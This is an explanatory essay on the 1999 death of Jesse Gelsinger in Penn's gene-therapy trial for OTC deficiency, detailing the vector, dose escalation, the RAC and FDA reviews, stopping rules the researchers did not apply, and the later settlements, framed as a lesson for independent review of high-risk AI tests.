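# The Gelsinger gene-therapy death and the case for independent review of high-risk AI tests

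## The trial, the death and the bodies that oversaw it

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Tucson, Arizona, died on 17 September 1999 in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn). Gene therapy means putting a working gene into a patient's cells. Four days before his death, researchers infused a genetically altered virus into an artery of his liver, and his immune system reacted so violently that his organs failed. According to Steinbrook's textbook chapter *The Gelsinger Case*, his was the first death directly attributed to gene therapy, and the case is among the defining ones in the recent history of research on people.

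Two hospital ethics boards, a federal expert committee and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) all reviewed the plans for Penn's trial before anyone received a dose. The case therefore bears on what outside reviewers can catch when they depend on the researchers for facts or have no power to stop the work. The same problem now arises with AI companies, which largely decide for themselves when to run hazardous tests on their models and when to release those models.

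### The disease and the vector

When the body breaks down protein it produces ammonia, which is toxic to the brain. A healthy liver converts the ammonia to urea, which leaves the body in urine. Ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) is one of the enzymes needed for this conversion, and people with OTC deficiency have too little of it or none. Between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 80,000 people have the condition. The gene is on the X chromosome, so boys suffer most. A boy with no working enzyme seems normal at birth, falls into a coma within 24 to 72 hours and usually dies within two weeks, according to *Assessment of Adenoviral Vector Safety and Toxicity* (2002), the report that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) commissioned after Gelsinger's death. People with a partial deficiency can live on a low-protein diet and drugs that remove nitrogen by another route, but the treatment only partly works,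 and each coma carries a 5 to 10% risk of death. A liver transplant supplies the enzyme, but the patient must then take immune-suppressing drugs for life.

Gelsinger had a partial deficiency because some of his cells carried a normal OTC gene, while others carried one with a large piece missing. He took nearly 50 pills a day, according to Distillations' *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019), and at 17 he stopped taking them regularly. In December 1998 he went into a coma and needed a ventilator. He recovered without apparent lasting damage, and by 1999 the disease was generally under control.

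The Penn team wanted to give the liver a working copy of the OTC gene. As the carrier, or vector, they chose an adenovirus, a type of cold virus that readily enters liver cells. They deleted two regions of its genes, E1 and E4, so that it could not multiply, and inserted the human OTC gene. The inserted gene does not join the cell's own chromosomes and can disappear as cells divide, a limit that the review *Gene therapy for urea cycle defects* notes for adenovirus vectors in general. This mattered less for the patients the team ultimately hoped to treat, newborns in an ammonia coma, who need the enzyme within a day or two. The immune system was a greater problem, because the modified virus still had a protein shell that the body recognises as an infection.

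### A safety trial in six doses

A phase I trial is an early test of a treatment in people, mainly to find a dose they can tolerate. The first participants receive very little, so that any harm appears early, and the researchers raise the dose from one group to the next. Nobody in the OTC trial could expect to get better by taking part. The researchers wrote in the consent form that they did not expect long-term metabolic improvement. They also warned that the infusion might make participants immune to the vector, which would rule out later treatment with it. Gelsinger seems to have understood these terms. He told his father, Paul Gelsinger, that the worst outcome was that he might die and help doctors save sick babies. But Paul believed from conversations with one of the researchers that the treatment was working in people, and he learned otherwise only after his son's death.

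James Wilson, Mark Batshaw and Steven Raper led the trial. Wilson directed Penn's Institute for Human Gene Therapy (the Institute), which made the vector. He was also the trial's sponsor, so he was legally responsible for it and for reporting on it to the FDA. Batshaw, a paediatrician, had helped to invent the standard drug treatment for OTC deficiency. Raper, a surgeon, looked after the participants in Penn's hospital.

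The team decided to enrol adults with mild or no symptoms instead of dying newborns. Adults could consent for themselves, whereas the parents of a dying baby would have to decide under extreme pressure. It would also have been hard to distinguish harm caused by the vector from the effects of the disease in a baby close to death. Some federal reviewers disliked the choice from the start, and Wilson (2009) wrote in *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency* that he had come to question it himself.

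The trial was to have 18 participants, in six cohorts of three. The first cohort received 2 × 10⁹ virus particles per kilogram of body weight. Each later dose was about three times the one before, up to 6 × 10¹¹ in the sixth cohort, 300 times the starting dose. According to Wilson, this top dose was one-seventeenth of the dose at which an older version of the vector had made macaques severely ill. Each participant received about an ounce of fluid over two hours, through a catheter that ran from the groin into the right hepatic artery.

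The first infusion took place on 7 April 1997. Over the next two and a half years the team treated fourteen women and four men, of whom Gelsinger was the last. The medical literature calls him "subject 019", although he was the eighteenth participant, because one woman was numbered twice: she dropped out as patient 001 and returned as patient 015. At a public inquiry into the death in December 1999, recorded in NIH's *Minutes of Symposium and Meeting* (1999), Raper listed the effects on the first 17 participants: fever, backache, nausea and vomiting, with falls in platelets and phosphate that were larger at higher doses. Some participants also had temporary rises in liver enzymes, which became important later. Of the eleven with symptoms of the disease, three showed a partial correction, but the effect was not statistically significant and did not increase with the dose.

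### 13 to 17 September 1999

Gelsinger had his screening tests in June 1999 and returned to Philadelphia on 9 September. On the morning of Monday 13 September, Raper infused 3.8 × 10¹³ particles into his liver. A 19-year-old woman, the first member of his cohort, had already received almost as many (3.6 × 10¹³) and had recovered after fever, flu-like symptoms and some temporary laboratory abnormalities.

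Gelsinger also had flu-like symptoms that day, as the team expected. About 18 hours after the infusion, his mental state changed and his skin turned yellow, neither of which had happened to any earlier participant. By the second evening he was essentially comatose. Doctors gave him dialysis and put him on a ventilator. His liver tests improved by the third day and then worsened again, while other organs failed. On 17 September a neurological examination showed that he had no prospect of a meaningful recovery. Doctors withdrew life support at about 2:30 that afternoon, according to Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade*. He died 98 hours after the gene transfer.

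Four years later, the researchers published their analysis in *Fatal systemic inflammatory response syndrome in a ornithine transcarbamylase deficient patient* (Raper, Chirmule and colleagues, 2003), which described inflammation throughout Gelsinger's body. Immediately after the infusion, his blood contained high levels of interleukin-6 and interleukin-10, two of the signalling proteins (cytokines) that regulate an immune response. His interleukin-6 stayed high, whereas in the other participants whose blood the team compared, it rose with the dose and then fell. His blood then clotted throughout his body, using up its clotting factors, and one organ after another failed. At autopsy, the team found DNA from the vector in most of his tissues.

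An NIH working group had by then reached much the same conclusion and had suggested how the vector had spread so far. Virus particles enter a cell through receptors on its surface. The group thought the dose had quickly filled the available receptors in the liver, so the surplus spilled into the bloodstream, reached other organs and the bone marrow, and provoked the immune system there. It judged a shock reaction to the vector the most likely cause of death. In December 1999, Raper had attributed the death to acute respiratory distress syndrome, in which the lungs fill with fluid, and was still considering a drug reaction or a viral infection as explanations for the bone marrow damage.

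Why Gelsinger died and the young woman did not is still unsettled. One possible cause is an earlier adenovirus infection. Wilson reported that Gelsinger had more antibodies against the vector before treatment than she did, but that animal experiments had failed to reproduce so large a difference in harm. Somanathan, Calcedo and Wilson (2020) later hypothesized in *Adenovirus-Antibody Complexes Contributed to Lethal Systemic Inflammation in a Gene Therapy Trial* that his immune system remembered a natural infection. The review *Cytokine Responses to Adenovirus and Adenovirus Vectors* describes an experiment on a blood sample frozen before his treatment, in which immune cells released very large amounts of interleukin-6 when exposed to the vector mixed with his blood. The review still lists the reason for the difference between the two participants as unknown.

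Arthur Beaudet, a specialist from Baylor College of Medicine, pointed out at the December 1999 meeting that the reaction to adenovirus hardly changes as the dose rises until, at some point, it climbs steeply. Near that point, ordinary differences between people could determine whether someone developed a fever or a fatal reaction. Wilson shared the concern and proposed smaller steps between doses in future trials. He also insisted that the team had never expected what happened to Gelsinger. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn researchers admit lapses in gene study* (1999) reported his position along with the researchers' admission that they should have told the FDA sooner about two participants who fell ill at lower doses.

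### Who oversaw the trial

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee at a hospital or university that must approve research on people and continue to review it. Its members read the research plan, known as the protocol, and the consent form. Researchers must report changes of plan and harm to participants to the board, which can suspend or withdraw its approval. Raper took the OTC protocol to the IRB at Penn's hospital, and Batshaw took it to the one at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, an affiliated institution. Wilson, however, lists IRBs at three institutions and a committee of Penn's clinical research centre as reviewers. Penn's boards had little time for any one study. According to Wilson, the university had four boards with a staff of five in 1999, and Steinbrook reports that soon after the death it had more than 3,900 active studies on people, or nearly a thousand per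 board.

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) was a panel of outside experts at the NIH, which funded much gene-transfer research, including this trial. It met in public and reviewed the animal data, trial design and consent form of selected protocols. Gene-transfer studies still needed the RAC's approval when it considered the OTC trial in December 1995, and it approved the trial over the objections of some members. By 1999, according to NIH minutes, the committee was advisory and its recommendations were not to be treated as final. The NIH could set conditions for institutions it funded, but the RAC had no power to halt a trial in progress.

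The FDA had that power. Nobody may give an experimental drug to people in the United States until the sponsor has filed an application with the agency, which can impose a "clinical hold", an order that stops a trial from starting or continuing. It put the OTC application on hold after the vector turned up in the ovaries of mice, then gave permission to enrol participants in October 1996. By September 1999, its file on the trial held 22 formal amendments and more than 50 other communications by fax, phone or letter. Jay Siegel, an FDA official, told the RAC that the agency seldom asked for such intensive contact.

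Penn also had a Conflict of Interest Standing Committee, which could examine its researchers' outside interests and recommend ways to manage them. In 1995 it reviewed Wilson's stake in Genovo, a gene-therapy company he had helped found, and let him keep it under restrictions. The committee was part of Penn, which also owned shares in Genovo.

Outsiders had therefore reviewed the trial's design, and the FDA had changed it. But most of what the agency knew about the treatment of participants came from the sponsor's reports. The inspection that exposed the extent of the protocol breaches began on 30 November 1999, more than ten weeks after Gelsinger died.

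### Investigations and settlements

The FDA put the OTC trial on hold when it learned how ill Gelsinger had become. The case became widely known on 29 September 1999, when the *Washington Post* reported it. About 450 people attended each of the first two days of the RAC's meeting that December. On 21 January 2000, two days after its inspection ended, the FDA (2000) wrote to the Institute that it had found "numerous serious deficiencies" in the monitoring of the trial. The FDA halted all of the Institute's clinical trials because the same weaknesses might expose other participants to unreasonable risk.

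The FDA sent Wilson warning letters in March and July 2000. In November it sent warning letters to Batshaw and Raper and began proceedings to bar Wilson from clinical research with experimental drugs. It cited six violations, many of which Wilson contested. In February 2002 the agency rejected his written explanations. Penn had announced in May 2000 that the Institute would stop running clinical trials, and the Institute closed in the summer of 2002.

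Gelsinger's family sued in September 2000. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Patient’s Family Sues Over Gene Study* reported that the defendants included the university, the three researchers and William Kelley, the former head of Penn's health system. The parties settled out of court that November and did not disclose the terms.

The federal government settled its case on 9 February 2005. It had alleged that the researchers and their institutions made false statements to the NIH, the FDA and the IRBs between July 1998 and September 1999, and that they continued the study after harm to participants should have ended it. According to the Justice Department's announcement, reprinted in Penn Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen’s Death* (2005), Penn paid $517,496, and Children's National Medical Center in Washington, where Batshaw worked, paid $514,622. None of the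 researchers or institutions admitted the allegations, and all maintained that they had acted lawfully. Under the settlement, Wilson could not sponsor an FDA-regulated trial for five years and could take part in research on people only under supervision. Batshaw and Raper accepted three years of lesser restrictions.

Wilson also agreed to write an article on the lessons of the trial. In that article, published in 2009, he called the level of non-compliance "inexcusable" and took full responsibility for it, but he still held that the data available at the time had not predicted the reaction that killed Gelsinger.

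## What federal reviewers questioned before the trial began

Sixteen months before the first infusion, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) debated the OTC protocol in public, and several members raised doubts that critics repeated after Gelsinger's death. The committee's *Minutes of Meeting* (1995) for 4 and 5 December record the objections, the researchers' answers and the vote. Readers can also use them to check Wilson's later claim that the available data had not predicted the fatal reaction.

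### The objections

Three members had reviewed the protocol in detail. The protocol described an earlier version of the vector than the one Gelsinger received. In that version, the researchers had deleted the E1 region and put a heat-sensitive mutation in a second gene, E2A, to weaken the virus further. They planned to treat half of the liver through a catheter threaded into the hepatic artery.

Robert Erickson of the University of Arizona objected to the choice of participants. People with partial OTC deficiency usually did well on the diet and drugs Batshaw had developed, and the plan also included women who carried the faulty gene but had never had symptoms. Erickson thought enrolling either group was unjustified, even though they could give informed consent. They had little to gain, because the new gene would work for only 60 to 70 days and the immune system would probably block a second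 dose. He also considered the catheter too invasive.

Erickson's main safety concern was the liver. Damaged liver cells leak enzymes into the blood, and in the researchers' baboons these enzymes had risen twice after the infusion, the second time 12-fold. The liver makes almost all of a person's OTC, and Erickson warned that an injury on that scale could set off an ammonia crisis in someone who already had little of it. He would have found the trial more acceptable if the researchers could give repeated doses through a vein and if they treated children whose lives were in danger.

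Rochelle Hirschhorn, who headed medical genetics at New York University's medical school, was more sympathetic to the idea. She saw an excellent scientific case for gene transfer to the liver, and thought men with partial deficiency and women with symptoms were suitable participants. She saw no clear reason to include women without symptoms, about 80% of whom would never develop any. She also doubted that the vector was ready. The E2A mutation disabled its gene at 39°C, so the gene would probably still work to some extent at the body's temperature of 37°C. Better vectors were on the way, and anyone who received this one might become immune to them. Hirschhorn suggested more animal studies first.

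The third reviewer, Kathleen McGraw of the State University of New York at Stony Brook, focused on the order of treatment and on recruitment. Men and women might react differently to the vector, but under the plan six women could fill the first two dose cohorts, and the first man would then start at the third dose. McGraw wanted two women and one man in every cohort. She also worried about the plan to recruit through a patients' foundation whose leaders had endorsed the study, because people who heard an optimistic account from someone they trusted might commit before they learned the risks.

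### The answers and the vote

Batshaw replied that 10 to 15% of women with the faulty gene would develop symptoms at some point, that no reliable test could identify them in advance, and that the first episode was often fatal. His team was developing a test in which the patient would take a little ammonia labelled with nitrogen-15, a harmless heavy form of nitrogen, and they would measure how much of it the body turned into urea.

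Wilson presented the animal data. A rhesus monkey given the highest dose of a first-generation vector had died within two days with extensive liver damage. The vector proposed for the trial had done less harm in both adult and newborn monkeys, and the first human dose would be far below any that had harmed an animal. The catheter was meant to confine the vector to part of the liver, but delivering it that way had proved as toxic in primates as infusing it into a vein, so Wilson and Batshaw agreed to use a vein instead.

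Stephen Straus, a committee member who worked at the NIH, was harder to satisfy. He questioned whether monkeys were a good guide, since human adenoviruses generally grow poorly in primate cells. He noted that adult monkeys suffered more liver damage than newborns and asked whether the adults had more immunity from earlier infections. Wilson did not know. Straus then asked whether such immunity could worsen the liver injury in adult patients. Wilson answered that in animals, it had been associated with less toxicity and less gene transfer.

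Erickson said that the discussion had allayed most of his concerns, and he proposed approval himself. Abbey Meyers, president of the National Organization for Rare Disorders, seconded the motion. The committee set five conditions, which the three primary reviewers were to check:

- The researchers would infuse the vector into a vein.
- They would use the nitrogen-15 test to decide which symptom-free carriers to exclude.
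- Participants would stay in isolation until they no longer shed the virus.
- People with hepatitis B or C could not take part.
- A revised consent form would cover autopsy, lifetime follow-up, barrier contraception and the risks of the new route.

Straus still found it hard to justify giving relatively healthy people a vector that was far from harmless. The motion passed 12 to 1, with 4 abstentions. The committee had been more evenly split over another protocol at the same meeting, a gene transfer for advanced breast and ovarian cancer, which it approved 11 to 5.

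None of the five conditions lowered a dose, set a limit on liver enzymes or included McGraw's request about men and women. The FDA made a similar request to McGraw's a year later. According to its *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002), a letter setting out its case against Wilson, the agency asked him by telephone in December 1996 to enrol only one man per cohort and always to treat that man third.

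### Healthy adults or dying infants

Steinbrook recounts that the researchers had first planned to treat dying newborns. That plan raised problems of consent and of telling the vector's effects from those of the disease. The researchers also had the views of affected families to consider. Batshaw told the RAC in December 1999 that his team had consulted the National Urea Cycle Disorders Foundation, a group of such families, and that a panel had unanimously favoured enrolling stable adults. Gary Chase, a RAC member from Georgetown University, had agreed in 1995 that researchers would not necessarily learn the most by treating the sickest people.

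Before the formal application, FDA staff also asked whether severely affected baby boys, who might otherwise die, would be more appropriate participants, according to the NIH minutes of the 1999 meeting. The sponsor replied that a baby's death would be hard to interpret, and the FDA let the adult trial go ahead.

The first argument for testing infants is that even a temporary supply of the enzyme might save one who has none that works. At the 1999 meeting, Beaudet, the Baylor specialist, added that adults with partial deficiency make some OTC of their own, so it is hard to show that the new gene has contributed anything, whereas any enzyme activity in a boy who makes none must come from the gene. After Gelsinger's death, Beaudet thought the best candidate might be a baby boy in stable condition waiting for a liver transplant, provided the animal data were strong. With a stable baby, the sponsor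 would have much less difficulty explaining a death, but the parents would still have to decide for him.

RAC members disagreed about how freely adults could consent to the trial. M. Therese Lysaught of the University of Dayton argued in 1995 that relatively healthy people could decide without the pressure of illness. Hirschhorn replied that a mother with a sick child is under more pressure than a mother who is ill herself. Patricia Simon, a trial participant, illustrates Hirschhorn's point. Simon had no symptoms, but she had cared for a son with OTC deficiency for the fourteen and a half years of his life. At the 1999 meeting, she spoke in favour of continuing gene-therapy trials, which she called the only hope for such families. She may have been well informed about the trial and still found it very hard to refuse.

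Steinbrook concludes that people could reasonably defend or criticise either choice of participants. Using adults made Gelsinger's death easier to interpret. Investigators traced it to the vector within months, which would have been much harder with a newborn already in a coma. Using adults also meant that the person who died had a disease that doctors could usually control.

Arthur Caplan, a prominent Penn bioethicist who had recommended enrolling adults, was a member of the department that Wilson chaired. The University of Pennsylvania's *Report of Independent Panel* (2000), written by outside experts appointed by Penn's president, also lists him on the Institute's executive committee. The panel called it "unwise" for bioethicists to report directly to an investigator or to the Institute's director if they were involved in decisions. It wanted an IRB with expertise in gene therapy to oversee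 such discussions. Gelsinger's family named Caplan in their lawsuit, but the settlement dismissed him from it.

The panel criticised Caplan's reporting line. He was advising on a trial whose sponsor headed his department, so his support could not count as an independent check. The panel left open whether his advice was wrong. Families and several RAC members also favoured enrolling adults, and Wilson said he had also consulted metabolic experts with no connection to the study. An ethicist from another university might well have agreed with them.

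The field was so small that independent oversight was hard to find. Nelson Wivel was the RAC's executive secretary in December 1995 and the Institute's deputy director by April 2000. The panel lists his Institute post without comment. Hirschhorn sat on the panel, although she had reviewed the OTC protocol for the RAC.

### The change of infusion route

The RAC's approval left open how the vector would enter the body. The FDA asked for studies of where the vector went after infusion into a vein. In mice it spread widely, and more of it reached the ovaries as the dose rose. It was still there 90 days later. Vector DNA in an egg or sperm cell might pass to a child. The RAC's policy at the time treated any trace in the reproductive organs as an "absolute stop", so the FDA put the application on hold.

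The researchers then proposed the vector without E1 and E4, which inflamed the liver less. When they gave it to baboons through the hepatic artery, they found no vector in the reproductive organs. The FDA judged the liver route safer and allowed it, dropping one of the RAC's conditions for the OTC trial to respect the committee's general policy on inherited changes.

That decision was reasonable, but it left questions the RAC could have asked. The worrying result came from mice and the reassuring one from baboons, and the researchers could give the baboons at most half the highest human dose. Differences between the species, or between versions of the vector, might have caused part of the apparent effect of the route. In 1995 Hirschhorn had doubted that injecting into a vein was safer, because the liver route was more selective. Wilson told her then that the two routes spread the vector in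 much the same way in primates.

Nobody took the change back to the committee. Batshaw apologised for this in December 1999, saying it had happened "at a time when the RAC's responsibilities were changing", Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld. Wilson called it an oversight. The Pink Sheet's *Gene Therapy Protocol Linked To Death Was Altered At FDA* reported that LeRoy Walters, who had chaired the 1995 meeting, and other committee members pointed out that the protocol had changed during the FDA's review.

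Meyers blamed the FDA as well as the researchers. In PBS NewsHour's *Questions and Answers with Abbey Meyers* (1999), she said the agency had approved what the RAC had specifically rejected, without using the expertise of its scientists. Siegel, the FDA official, told the 1999 meeting that the agency always considered the RAC's advice carefully, and that later changes are to be expected because a review reflects what reviewers know at the time. That explains why the FDA changed the route, but not why the committee never heard about the change.

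Part of the explanation is that the FDA dealt mainly with a trial's sponsor and the NIH with its investigators, and that the law required the FDA to keep the contents of drug applications confidential. Yet Philip Noguchi of the FDA attended the RAC's meetings as a non-voting representative and could at least have raised the issue. The committee knew that changes to approved protocols were a problem. Earlier in the same December 1995 meeting, Hirschhorn had asked how members could tell whether amendments were really minor, and Walters had listed the lack of a way to handle major ones among the issues to resolve. By the end of 1999 the FDA had published a procedure for telling the NIH about changes to gene-therapy protocols.

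The FDA could also lose track of its own requests. In June 1996 it asked Wilson to warn participants about possible effects on reproductive cells and to tell them not to donate blood, eggs or sperm. Wilson wrote in October that he had added the instruction about donation. According to the FDA's 2002 letter, neither the warning nor the instruction appeared in the consent forms he sent to the IRBs, and Wilson acknowledged that they should have. Comparing his written assurance, which the FDA had on file, with the form the IRBs had would have exposed the omission.

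Gelsinger would probably have died even if the researchers had infused the vector into a vein instead. That would have sent it straight into his general circulation, where vector that spilled out of his liver is thought to have provoked the immune reaction. Anne Pilaro, who reviewed the animal studies for the FDA, reported in 1999 that the vectors became toxic to the liver above a threshold dose whichever route researchers used.

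### How the RAC lost its power of approval

When gene-transfer trials began around 1990, almost every protocol set a precedent, and the RAC reviewed each one. By 1995 it had recommended 113 for approval, and fears about the field's safety had eased. That April, the NIH exempted routine protocols from RAC review, according to *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), a report by a working group the agency set up after Gelsinger's death.

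After the OTC vote, the next item on the agenda was the committee's future. Lana Skirboll, the NIH's associate director for science policy, told members that critics accused the RAC of delaying new therapies and duplicating the FDA's work. The NIH's director, Harold Varmus, could abolish the committee, leave it alone or take away its power to approve individual experiments. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) records that he proposed abolishing it in July 1996. The plan drew 71 written comments, according to a February notice from the NIH (1997). The agency then decided to keep the committee but take away that power.

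The change took effect in October 1997. The NIH (1997) justified it as a way to eliminate duplicate federal approvals, in line with a White House drive to streamline government. The RAC eventually recommended the proposals for approval after reviewing them at three meetings, according to the official NIH notice (1997).

These dates weaken Batshaw's explanation. The first participant received the vector in April 1997, six months before the RAC lost its approval power, so novel protocols still needed the committee's approval when the route changed. The researchers may have thought the RAC would soon disappear, but its condition was still in force.

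From October 1997 the RAC could only advise. It selected about a tenth of protocols for public discussion, and researchers could enrol participants before that discussion took place. The working group thought the loss of approval power had probably done harm, because the RAC could no longer use its decisions to establish which kinds of trial were scientifically and ethically acceptable. Many people also felt that the change had made membership less attractive and given researchers the impression that the RAC's recommendations did not matter.

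Many people thought the RAC's veto did not need to be restored, because protocols already went through scientific peer review for NIH funding, FDA authorisation and review by local boards. When the working group pressed RAC members on whether they wanted the veto back, it found that they cared most that nobody should enter a novel trial before the committee had discussed it. The group unanimously recommended such a rule, and the NIH amended its enrolment requirements in October 2000.

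The working group based its account of the damage largely on testimony and opinion, and the account only partly fits the OTC trial. The RAC had a veto in 1995 and approved the trial with conditions, but it had no reliable way to learn what happened to them afterwards. A rule on the timing of RAC discussion would not have helped, because the RAC had discussed this protocol well before anyone enrolled.

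### Liver injury and the reaction that killed Gelsinger

In 1995, Erickson and Straus described the danger of liver injury, which Erickson feared could bring on an ammonia crisis. Lysaught named two major risks for healthy volunteers: liver damage and an immunity that would rule out later treatment. According to Steinbrook, the consent form listed similar risks: liver inflammation, an immune response that would damage the liver, and the loss of future treatment with the vector.

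Gelsinger's illness took a different course, with an immune reaction that began almost at once and involved his whole body. Raper told the 1999 meeting that there was little evidence that the vector had caused hepatitis. Between 40 and 50% of the liver had died, but the pattern suggested a lack of oxygen. His ammonia had fallen in the first hours after the infusion. Wilson said the animal studies had never shown the lung complications that followed.

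In 1995, members discussed the immune system as an obstacle to repeated doses and as a cause of liver damage. The recorded discussion contains no warning of a body-wide inflammatory reaction within hours. Straus came closest when he asked about earlier infections, but he too was asking about the liver. If Wilson's later hypothesis about immune memory of a natural infection is right, the reassuring animal result he gave Straus was a poor guide to what could happen in a person.

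The minutes support Wilson's claim about the particular reaction, since no reviewer predicted it. They give less support to the broader claim that nobody saw serious danger. Even without knowing exactly how the vector might cause harm, Straus could argue that relatively healthy people should not receive it. But the committee's compromise dealt mainly with women who had no symptoms. Gelsinger, a man with partial deficiency, belonged to the group that Hirschhorn had considered appropriate.

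## Stopping rules and entry limits that were not applied

The RAC and the FDA had agreed that fairly healthy people could receive a vector known to injure the liver. To protect them, the protocol limited who could take part and set out when the trial had to stop. But the researchers who wrote those rules also applied them, and several times they went ahead when the protocol did not allow it.

### The stopping rule

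Under Section 4.3 of the protocol, the study would go on hold if two participants developed Grade II toxicity, and would stay on hold until the investigators, the IRBs at both hospitals and the FDA had all accepted an explanation. The study would "also be halted" if one participant developed Grade III toxicity or worse.

The team graded side effects on a scale adapted from one for chemotherapy trials, in which Grades I and II counted as mild and Grades III and IV as significant. The FDA's *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceeding and Opportunity to Explain* (2000), the letter that began the case against Wilson, gives examples for liver enzymes. A level 1.6 to 2 times the upper limit of normal was Grade I, 3.4 to 3.7 times was Grade II, and 5.5 times was Grade III.

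Someone with a Grade III result could feel well. Siegel, the FDA official, explained to the RAC in December 1999 that "severe" describes the grade of a side effect, whereas "serious" describes its consequences, such as a longer hospital stay. A large but brief rise in liver enzymes could be severe without being serious. Section 4.3 depended on severity, so a participant's result could trigger a halt even if the participant recovered within days.

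The wording did not make clear whether the two Grade II cases had to occur in the same cohort, or who could restart the study after a Grade III case. According to NIH minutes, Thomas Eggerman, an FDA medical officer who helped inspect the Institute, said either condition would lead to a hold until Penn's IRB and the FDA accepted an explanation.

### Applying the rule to each cohort

The FDA blacked out the participants' numbers in the letters it released, but most can be worked out. Since patient 001 returned as 015, the 18 people who received the vector were numbers 002 to 019. Each full cohort had three members, except the fourth, which had four because the FDA added one. The woman treated before Gelsinger was 018, the first member of cohort six. Counting from her number gives the participant numbers below, and the roughly threefold dose increase between cohorts gives the doses.

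| Cohort | Particles per kg | Participants (inferred) | Toxicity according to the FDA | Required by section 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 × 10⁹ | 002–004 | Grade I and II reactions | Possibly a hold |
| Two | 6 × 10⁹ | 005–007 | Grade II in at least two people | Hold |
| Three | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 008–010 | Grade II in at least two people | Hold |
| Four | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 011–014 | Grade III in all four people | Halt |
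| Five | 2 × 10¹¹ | 015–017 | Grade III in at least one person | Halt |
| Six | 6 × 10¹¹ | 018 and 019 | Grade III in 018, before Gelsinger's infusion | Halt |

"At least two" is also an inference, because the FDA wrote "Subjects" in the plural before the blacked-out numbers.

The safer conclusion is that the first hold was due in cohort two, when at most six people had received the vector. The FDA's list of toxicities that the team should have reported under section 4.3 begins with that cohort. A hold may have been due in the first cohort, because the FDA's 2002 letter refers to Grade I and Grade II reactions in "each of the first three subjects". Read literally, this means that two people had reached Grade II before the trial moved to its second dose. But those reactions may not have been among the ones the protocol counted towards stopping.

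The team discussed its results with the FDA after each of the first three cohorts, and the agency let it continue. The FDA's permission alone did not satisfy section 4.3, which also required both IRBs to accept an explanation. According to the FDA, the team had not reported the Grade II cases to the IRBs as the protocol required.

The first halt was due on 25 June 1998, when, according to the FDA, one of the first ten participants had a Grade III rise in liver enzymes, with one enzyme reaching 7.9 times the upper limit of normal. The participant was almost certainly 011, the tenth person treated and the first in cohort four, since the FDA listed no Grade III cases in earlier cohorts. However, another participant left hospital with a Grade III level of GGT, a liver enzyme that the laboratory did not routinely measure, and the FDA's letter does not give that participant's cohort.

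At first the team consulted the FDA about its Grade III cases. The FDA acknowledged that Wilson had discussed some of them, presumably those of 011 and 012, and that it had let him enrol one more person after each report. He had offered explanations based on the participants' medical histories. In January 1999 he told the agency that he would no longer enrol people with a history of intravenous drug administration or on long-term treatment with Dilantin or Lamictal, two epilepsy drugs, which suggests that he had cited these factors in some of his explanations.

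In the next case, participant 013 had a liver enzyme at 5.3 times the upper limit, and the team treated participant 014 without consulting the FDA. Participant 014's enzymes then rose to between five and six times the limit. Raper admitted in December 1999 that the team should have contacted the FDA between the two infusions.

The team also did not talk to the FDA before starting cohort five, though it had done so before every earlier dose increase. It had sent a written summary of cohort four with a request to proceed, but Raper also admitted that nobody followed up by telephone. The consent form had told participants that the team would discuss each group's results with the FDA before moving to the next dose, so people who joined cohort five had reason to believe that the agency had taken part in a decision the team had made alone.

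Penn replied to the FDA's inspection findings in February 2000. The University of Pennsylvania Almanac summarised its defence in *Institute for Human Gene Therapy's Response to FDA*. The Institute conceded that it had sent data on two participants months late and should have discussed them with the agency before proceeding. But the FDA had held those data for more than six months when it approved cohort six in August 1999. This is a reasonable defence of starting cohort six, but it doesn't justify treating participant 014 or starting cohort five.

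It also does not cover what happened within cohort six. Participant 018 developed a Grade III fever and a Grade III fall in phosphate after the FDA had approved the cohort. Under section 4.3, the trial should then have halted, and Gelsinger should not have received the vector until someone had cleared the trial to resume. In November 2000, the FDA included this case among five unexplained Grade III cases after which Wilson had not stopped the study. By February 2002, it had reduced that charge to two cases, both involving liver enzymes and presumably those of participants 013 and 014.

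The cases involving only fever and low phosphate were weaker grounds for a charge. Fever was common in the trial, and the participants recovered. A rule that required a halt this often may have been too strict or based on a scale poorly suited to this vector. The FDA's decisions in cohort four show that a Grade III case did not have to end the trial. But if the investigators thought the rule was wrong, they could have asked the FDA and the IRBs to change it.

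Eight people received the vector after the first Grade III case, some of them with the FDA's agreement. Batshaw told the RAC that the study had continued to the highest dose because lower doses had been only partly effective. The protocol allowed the team to finish early if the treatment clearly worked without causing toxicity, but under section 4.3, a disappointing result at one dose did not justify continuing after a Grade III case.

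### Changes that reviewers did not see

The protocol went through four revisions, one of which contained as many as 54 changes. In his 2009 article, Wilson called the protocol a "living document" and conceded that the team had not adequately reported all the changes to the IRBs and the FDA. He wrote that this led to confusion within the team and misunderstandings with the FDA.

Version 4 changed the stopping rule. The team revised the rule, in section 4.3, and a section on defining toxicity in July 1998 and again in November. The July revision came within weeks of the first Grade III case, but the FDA did not describe the new wording in its letters, so the timing does not prove that the researchers loosened the rule. Wilson never sent version 4 to the FDA, and the agency held him to the earlier text. The team did submit version 4 to an IRB, so the FDA and the IRB were working from different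 versions of the stopping rule.

An earlier revision had changed who could take part. The team submitted version 2 to Penn's IRB in August 1997 and told the board that the preface listed all modifications. The preface listed dozens but left out two important ones. The team had raised the limit on ammonia in the blood from 50 to 70 micromoles per litre, a change that appeared only on page 19. It had also stopped excluding people with a history of liver or vascular disease. One participant had an inherited liver condition that should have excluded them under the old rule.

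The FDA argued that the missing entry had hidden the liver-disease change from reviewers, so the change was never part of the approved plan. Eggerman still listed a history of liver disease as a reason for exclusion when he described the trial's design to the RAC in December 1999. He may have been describing the original design, but his account fits the FDA's claim that its reviewers had missed the change.

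### Gelsinger's ammonia level

Gelsinger's ammonia was 114 micromoles per litre three days before his infusion and 91 the day before, according to the FDA. Normal levels are 15 to 35, and the protocol required a level below 70. The agency blacked out the participant number, but Wilson later confirmed that the allegation concerned Gelsinger.

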